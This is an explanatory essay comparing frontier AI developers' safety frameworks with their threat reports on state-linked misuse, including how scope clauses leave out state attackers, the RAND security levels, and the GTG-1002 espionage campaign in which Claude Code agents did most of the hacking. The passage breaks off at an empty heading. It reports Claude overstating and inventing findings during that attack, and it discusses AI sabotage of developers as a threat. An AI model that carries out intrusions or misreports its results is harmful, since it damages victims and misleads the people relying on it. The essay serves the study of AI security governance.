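# State attackers in AI developers' safety frameworks and threat reports

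## Two documents that describe attackers

Developers of advanced AI models publish two kinds of document about people who might attack or abuse those models. A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards those abilities require. A threat report describes people the developer caught misusing its models and what it did about them. Governments appear in the frameworks mostly as possible thieves of the models, and in the threat reports mostly as actual users.

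In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excluded most nation-state attackers from the threats that ASL-3's security measures had to withstand. Six months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies.

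If a company's safety policy does not promise to stop well-resourced governments, and its threat report identifies government hackers among its users, do the two documents describe different attackers? And how much can the company still claim for the policy?

### Safety frameworks

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023. The first version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's comparison of the texts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

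Under most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, tests new models against it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches or nears it. The threshold behind ASL-3, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 reached this threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule that out. A threshold of this kind depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than without it, so whoever writes the threshold has to decide which attacker to consider.

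Anthropic and OpenAI handle most approvals internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board's members. The same two officers approve the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its current models. The board and the trust must also explicitly approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the accounts of possible harm that the company uses to set its thresholds.

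A framework's promises can change a good deal between versions. Anthropic used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI of the policy rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other harms through the usage policy that binds its customers.

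California's Senate Bill 53 now makes some of this mandatory. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set their thresholds and protect unreleased models from theft.

### Threat reports

Investigators write the threat reports. At Anthropic, this is the job of the Threat Intelligence team, which looks into real cases of misuse and is part of the company's larger safeguards organisation. The team published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers operations from the preceding months in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities into other models. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports.

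Threat reports are meant for people who have to defend something. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it wanted to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their own defences, which is why most of that report covers how the attackers worked. Attribution and disruption also matter for any comparison with the frameworks. Attribution is the investigators' judgement of who was behind an operation, which they may hold with more or less confidence. Disruption is what the company did once it noticed the operation. In the November case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it saw fit and coordinated with the authorities. It also improved the automated filters that look for hacking.

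These reports cover only selected cases. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. The company also sees only what people do with Claude, not what they do with a competitor's model or one they run themselves. Readers therefore cannot tell from a threat report how many government operators use a model, or what share of them the company catches.

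### Two routes to a model's abilities

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. An attacker who wants those abilities can steal the weights or misuse the model through the developer's app or programming interface. Anthropic names both routes in its current policy.

Theft is attractive because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on preventing such theft, makes this point. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief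 can then use the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which Anthropic considers likely to be easy.

Defences against theft control who can reach the model weights and how fast they can be copied out. Under ASL-3, an Anthropic employee who needs access to them must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are such a large file, a slow enough connection should give the security team time to notice someone copying them.

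Misusing the product requires none of this access. The attacker opens an account and types requests, while the weights stay with the developer. The safeguards therefore apply to the conversation, starting with Anthropic training Claude to refuse harmful requests. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's restrictions. If these safeguards fail, Anthropic can still close the account.

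Each set of defences therefore does little against the attacks the other is meant to stop. Two-person approval for access to the weights does not hinder a customer who asks Claude to look for holes in a ministry's network, since the customer never accesses the weights. A classifier or a ban has no effect on a copy running on a thief's own hardware. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* states that safeguards on the product work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Stealing the weights removes those safeguards for whoever holds the copy, while a successful jailbreak does not give the attacker the weights.

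The two texts from 2025 concern different kinds of attack. Anthropic's exclusion of nation-states applies to its standard against weight theft, whereas the Chinese group used Anthropic's product.

Distillation doesn't fit neatly into either route. An attacker asks a model many questions through the product and trains another model on the answers, which can reproduce some of the original's abilities without anyone accessing the file. RAND lists it among the ways to steal a model, Anthropic reports it as a form of misuse, and xAI's framework covers it under information security.

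### The RAND scales

*Securing AI Model Weights* gives developers a way to grade the attackers a safeguard should withstand, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describe what an attacker can bring to a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the security levels in their frameworks. The definitions below follow the reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

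| Capacity | Resources for one operation | Example attackers | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security experience, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups in low-priority attacks | SL2 |
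| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but sensitive access | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
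| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The benchmark at OC1 and OC2 is a single person, with more skill and time at OC2. OC3 covers organised teams. It also includes insiders, because a robust defence against them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures differ. The important change is at OC4, where attackers can draw on a government's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications, and can combine hacking with human spies and physical break-ins. OC5 describes the same sort of effort on a far larger scale, with up to a hundred times the budget.

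State programmes therefore sit mainly at OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful to which such a state gives its highest priority. The promised protection also weakens towards the top of the scale. RAND says a system at SL3 can "likely" thwart an OC3 attack, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most OC5 operations.

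Three features of the scales affect how far they can settle an argument about state attackers.

- They grade operations and not organisations. RAND treats the example attackers as illustrations and the levels as points on a continuum. A government hacking group that sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies may be working at OC2 that day.
- The evidence is thinnest where states sit. The experts agreed much more closely about attackers up to OC3 than about those above it, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.
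- They concern theft. RAND left the misuse of legitimate programming interfaces out of its study, so a company's security level tells a reader nothing about how well its product safeguards would hold against a government employee with an ordinary account.

A company may also be unable to reach the upper security levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scales from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They concluded that protection at levels 4 and 5 could mean isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and that some of this might need government help. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic similarly wrote that strong protection against misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone.

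### The range of state actors

The term "state actor" covers any government body, or group working for one, that attacks or misuses AI systems. It includes elite intelligence services that can spend years on one target, ordinary agencies with modest budgets, private contractors that hack for a ministry, and propaganda offices that need several hundred social media posts quickly. Anthropic's policies cover some of this range. A weapons threshold in the 2025 version of the RSP refers to "moderately resourced state programs", and the current version refers to users backed by "top-tier states".

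For threat reports, investigators often have to infer a government connection from how an account behaves. "State-linked operator" is the more cautious term for a user whom a report connects to a government with some stated degree of confidence, whether or not anyone has proved the link.

These bodies want different things from a model and need different resources to get them. The intelligence service might want the weights and might have the people and money to try to steal them. The propaganda office wants fluent text in a foreign language, which it can get with an ordinary subscription. Its work involves no break-in, so it does not fit naturally on the RAND scales, even if the government that pays for it also runs operations at OC5.

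## How the frameworks leave state attackers out

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all written frameworks that don't require safeguards to stop the best-resourced governments. From 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic listed the attackers that its security did not have to withstand. For most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, Google recommends a security level designed to stop attackers without state backing. OpenAI bases its main biological threshold on what a novice could do with the model, and its security requirements don't specify how capable an attacker they should stop.

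A scope clause is the part of a framework that specifies which attackers a safeguard is, or is not, meant to withstand. Some of these clauses are no longer than a footnote. The companies' stated reasons for them need as much attention as the wording, because a reason that applies to biological weapons may not apply to hacking.

### Anthropic's list of attackers

The list of attackers in and out of scope belonged to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the half of ASL-3 that protects model weights. Anthropic clarified that scope in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and kept the list until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The 2024 update also dropped a promise to protect models at the level below, ASL-2, against distillation, because Anthropic reasoned that those models had not yet reached a dangerous threshold.

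The table follows version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

| Attacker | Must ASL-3 security withstand them? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | Yes |
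| State-sponsored programmes that "specifically target us" | No |
| About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws | No |
| Employees with no access to the systems that process model weights | Yes |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | No |
| Employees whom a state has compromised | No |

The standard covers some state attacks but not others. It covers a government that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, including Anthropic, but not the same government if it studies Anthropic's network, devises a new way in or recruits one of its engineers. An intelligence service determined to get the weights would presumably do one of those things, so the standard mainly covers less determined attacks by states.

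Anthropic described the exclusion more broadly in the report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. It put "nation-state attackers" out of scope, along with attackers at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group that breaks into a network and stays there. Only "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" remained in scope. Some of the measures in the report fit this narrower aim, such as software controls on staff laptops that block "less sophisticated malware".

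Anthropic did not have to show that its defences would work against an out-of-scope attacker before it released a model, but it still has some defence against one. Two-person approval for access to the weights would get in the way of a spy as well as a thief working alone, and Anthropic included the coercion of employees among the routes of attack it had studied.

### Why Anthropic thought the exclusion was safe

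Anthropic's stated reason for excluding state attackers is that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This argument depends on how the policy's thresholds relate to each other.

Anthropic first tested a model against the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It compared the help the model gave an amateur with what the same person could have done using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Whenever Anthropic applied ASL-3, it also checked that the model was still well short of the next threshold. From March 2025 that threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", which Anthropic defined as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons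 team.

A model that passes the second assessment is therefore useful to amateurs but of little use to a government's weapons scientists, so stealing it would add little to what the government could already do. A model that failed would need the stricter ASL-4 standard, whose security part "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic had not yet written the detailed requirements for ASL-4.

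This argument is reasonable when applied to weapons of mass destruction, provided that the tests are good enough to support it, but much weaker when applied to hacking. The 2025 policy had no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic listed them separately for "ongoing assessment" because it did not yet know when they would require stronger safeguards or what those safeguards should be. The second assessment compared a model with the policy's thresholds, so a model could pass it and still be valuable to a government's hackers.

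The argument also has a gap concerning AI research. The policy had two thresholds for models that speed up AI development. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and it required only ASL-3 security. The higher one, which required protection against states, was the ability to help compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, into one. A government with its own AI programme would have an obvious use for a model between the two thresholds. Anthropic answered that the dangers it associated with the lower threshold generally came from the AI system sabotaging the company from within, and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

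Testing has also become harder. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

The list of excluded attackers applied only to theft. Under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covered misuse through the product, Anthropic had to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" would be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. That standard excluded no one by name. However, the policy's summary table describes the two standards together as protecting against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries". A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic had also designed its product safeguards with non-state users in mind.

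### The May 2025 change on insiders

Until May 2025, the only employees Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its framework widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision that amended a footnote. The change took effect in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3 to a released model.

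The footnote defines an insider's sophistication by access, not skill. A "basic" insider has neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can ask for temporary access. The main text of the policy still listed "internal employees" as in scope, but the footnote excluded everyone whose job let them reach the weights.

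In the changelog to its current policy, Anthropic explains the change separately for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats the safeguards, is more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the risk much. For AI research, the danger was again sabotage by the AI system itself.

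The argument about weapons depends on the assumption that a thief keeps the model. If an insider or the government behind them published or resold the weights, many people would have a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could not recall published weights. The explanation does not address this possibility, which may be unlikely because a state that went to the trouble of recruiting an employee would have good reason to keep the model to itself.

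### Google's recommended security level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) does not list excluded attackers. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and recommends a level of security for each. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The number refers to the RAND scale, on which level 2 should stop a lone professional hacker. The plus sign stands for extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, round-the-clock incident response and exercises in which testers imitate advanced persistent threat groups. Many such groups work for governments, so the exercises may rehearse state attacks even though the stated aim covers only non-state attackers. Google says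 it has adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists under them.

Google gives a separate reason for each of the three recommendations. On CBRN weapons, it accepts that a theft or leak could be "highly damaging", because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are "low to medium resourced actors", who are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google puts them below level 3 of RAND's attacker scale, the level for large criminal groups. Like Anthropic's explanation of the insider change, this argument works only if whoever steals the model is also the one who uses it. A capable group could steal a model it has little use for and pass it to others who need it more.

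Google's argument about cyberattacks is different and more candid. It grants that models able to greatly assist an attack "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but argues that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" would limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that higher security, which would hinder innovation, is probably not warranted.

Whether that is wise depends largely on how quickly defenders could adjust and whether they would know they had to. If criminals used a stolen model to attack thousands of companies, the victims would notice and have a strong reason to use AI to find and fix their own flaws. If a government used one to read a few ministries' email, it might give nobody a reason to react. Google could reply that its framework deals with harm "at severe scale", and that a handful of quiet break-ins does not qualify. In that case, the threshold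 leaves out much of what states do with hacking tools, regardless of who holds the weights.

Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It recommends the same security level for manipulation because the harm would build up more slowly and society has other defences against it.

Google recommends a higher security level only for models that speed up AI research. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends level 4, which RAND designed to stop most state-sponsored operations. Someone who stole such a model could use it to build much more powerful ones, and Google judges that this justifies security measures that slow its own work. It emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together.

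Google describes these levels as the minimum that the field should apply, but it allows itself to go ahead with less if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It also notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommendation. The recommended level for a model therefore indicates roughly which attackers Google considers worth planning for, but not which ones it could stop.

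### OpenAI's novice threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) leaves out state attackers mostly because it covers only "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most espionage would cause far less harm than that. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

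Within that limit, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms from weaker attackers tend to meet the "net new" criterion more easily. A harm counts as new if it could not have been caused with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or by "that threat actor". A terrorist cell that gains the ability to make a nerve agent clearly meets this test, but a government that has had a chemical weapons programme for decades meets it only if the model makes its work much cheaper or larger in scale.

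OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI associates this threshold with the risk of more frequent terror attacks "by non-state actors". A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. OpenAI does not say there whether the expert might work for a government.

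In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a list of research topics. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a weapon that takes a state to build. OpenAI explained that a bomb requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

The cyber thresholds are different because they describe only what the model can do, without specifying who uses it. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out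 new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Government hackers could use such a model as easily as anyone else, and the wording does not exclude them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its second cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, but specifies that the model must give substantial uplift "to small organizations". It therefore measures cyber capability by what a small group gains, which the Preparedness Framework does not do. It also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the newer document supplements it rather than replacing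 it.

Neither document says how capable a thief OpenAI's security should be able to stop. For models at the High level, OpenAI requires layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. It says these should protect against "external and internal adversaries" and follow established industry standards, but it does not refer to the RAND levels or list any attackers. Readers therefore have to guess whether an intelligence service is out of scope, which they can see in Anthropic's case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

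### Persuasion leaves the framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe and do. This ability would interest governments that run propaganda operations. The 2025 version removed the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

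OpenAI explained that persuasion does not fit its criteria, given the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and "ongoing investigations into misuse" of its products, including influence operations. OpenAI thus gave its threat investigators part of a job that had belonged to the safety framework. Unlike a framework threshold, which can hold up a model's release, an investigation begins after people are already using the model.

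The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the explanation "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion calls partly for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He noted that the 2023 version of the framework had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. It would be hard to dismiss a model that powerful as society's problem to solve. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for the propaganda that governments already produce, because it is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a batch of social media posts.

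The 2026 legal document covers influence operations again, listing "harmful manipulation" as a risk category and mentioning election interference. OpenAI sets no capability tiers for this category, calls its approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

### OpenAI's framework under revision

OpenAI intends to change the Preparedness Framework again. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI will halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption for the weights,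 and says the company was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It does not specify which attackers the protection for the weights should withstand.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. Most of the changes OpenAI described in August concern models that misbehave during training and testing. They include monitoring a model's reasoning, cutting research systems off from the internet and requiring stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. These measures might also hinder spies, but OpenAI did not present them as a defense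 against governments.

The April 2025 thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. The thresholds OpenAI used for this decision, its most serious on cyber risk so far, do not mention who the attacker might be.

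### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic removed the list of excluded attackers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It describes what a developer should be able to argue about its models at each level of capability, with more formidable attackers considered at higher levels. Alongside each recommendation to the industry, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself.

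| What the model can do | Attackers in the industry recommendation | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Individual users and relatively small teams"; opportunistic thieves | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Stand in for the few hundred or so experts needed to develop new ones | "Well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers |
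| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Any users, "including those backed by top-tier states"; insiders with the highest access | Run ambitious security research projects; log and analyse all critical AI development; publish reports with outside review |

Another threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage their developer or another institution that relies on them, so there is no human attacker to specify.

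The current policy therefore names states, most of which the earlier list left out. But it names them in the recommendations that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone, because a company that paused by itself could leave AI development to less careful competitors. For the highest threshold, Anthropic itself plans to explore "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". It commits to doing this research but does not promise that the research will succeed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the research projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals for each.

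For the lowest threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed when targeted state attacks were out of scope. The text no longer contains that exclusion, but the safeguards built under it remain the baseline. The plan for the middle threshold starts from the same baseline, although the recommendation next to it calls for security roughly at RAND's level 4.

The suggested security for the highest threshold is also roughly level 4. A "top-tier" state that made stealing a model one of its highest priorities would be working at level 5, so the recommendation is not designed to stop the best effort of an attacker the policy itself names. Anthropic qualifies the figure with "likely" and "roughly", and says that developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not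 have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

The recommendation reverses the 2025 position on insiders. At the highest threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with maximum access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 standard excluded any employee who could even request access to the weights.

Anthropic makes a firmer commitment in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model at the highest threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will also delay if necessary to match their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell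 whether either situation applies. Its commitment to guard against top-tier states therefore depends on what it can find out about other companies.

The table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks. The 2025 policy had at least listed cyber operations for ongoing assessment. The current policy mentions weapons development and robotics among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, but it sets no threshold for a model that helps someone break into computer networks. Anthropic restricts the policy to the most severe harms, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

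Because of the missing row, Anthropic's main safety policy gives no level of hacking ability at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards, against a government or anyone else. Anthropic may still have written commitments on cyberattacks elsewhere. According to a footnote, it meets the requirements of laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI does the same in a document that includes a full set of cyber tiers.

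## What the threat reports say state-linked operators did

Most of the state-linked operators in the threat reports used AI models to spy on other governments, spread propaganda or keep track of dissidents, and a few used them to work on weapons. The models did anything from polishing a memo to running most of a break-in. The companies are much surer of the government connection in some cases than in others.

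Anthropic labels the actors it tracks with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number. Google uses APT, for advanced persistent threat, and UNC, for clusters of activity it has not yet categorised.

### GTG-1002: espionage run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage operation it made public that November. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

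The operators built software to run and coordinate groups of Claude Code agents, copies of Anthropic's programming tool that can act on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

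The percentage measures how much of the labour Claude did, but people kept control of the decisions on which the rest depended. It is also a poor measure of success, because Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, so Claude helped them mainly by doing the work of a large team. Anthropic also found signs that they handed their access to other teams afterwards, as an organised intelligence service might.

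### Doubts about GTG-1002

Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported in November 2025 that several security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse other users or give them nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Other researchers compared AI to long-standing hacking toolkits, which save attackers time without making their attacks much more severe.

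Critics also objected to the lack of evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their own networks. It also called the group Chinese and state-sponsored without explaining what connected the group to the Chinese government.

The objections about capability are partly compatible with Anthropic's account, because a model can do most of the work in an operation that mostly fails. Anthropic itself reported few successes and many false findings. The objection about evidence is harder to answer because outsiders cannot check the attribution.

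Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Its September 2026 threat report partly meets the demand for evidence by including indicators of compromise for many of the newer cases. Anthropic also says in that report that GTG-1002's methods have spread to "every class of actors we investigated". If so, the claim that a model can run much of an attack no longer depends on one disputed case. The attribution to China still depends on that case, and Anthropic now refers more cautiously to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

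The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a suspected Chinese group that targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with agentic tools, which let a model choose and carry out a series of steps. Google did not report whether the group broke into either target. The case supports Anthropic's claim about how such groups now work, but does not confirm who was behind GTG-1002.

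### Chinese influence operations

OpenAI's most detailed Chinese case, described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), involves a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account gave OpenAI a view of a much larger organisation. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it.

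The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. They mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. They also described offline harassment, including a case in which Chinese operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident. ChatGPT was used mainly for editing. The teams seem to have relied on AI models they ran themselves, many of them Chinese, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts it traced.

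The results were uneven. In one report, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. The videos that OpenAI found attacking Takaichi had at most four views each. However, the user claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up, and OpenAI warns against dismissing those claims.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more groups of accounts. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the second group's activity at the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. OpenAI found no evidence that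 either campaign had reached much beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI's February report also covers accounts, probably run from China, that drafted emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. The emails resembled the approaches foreign intelligence services use to recruit sources. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent them, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

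### Chinese surveillance

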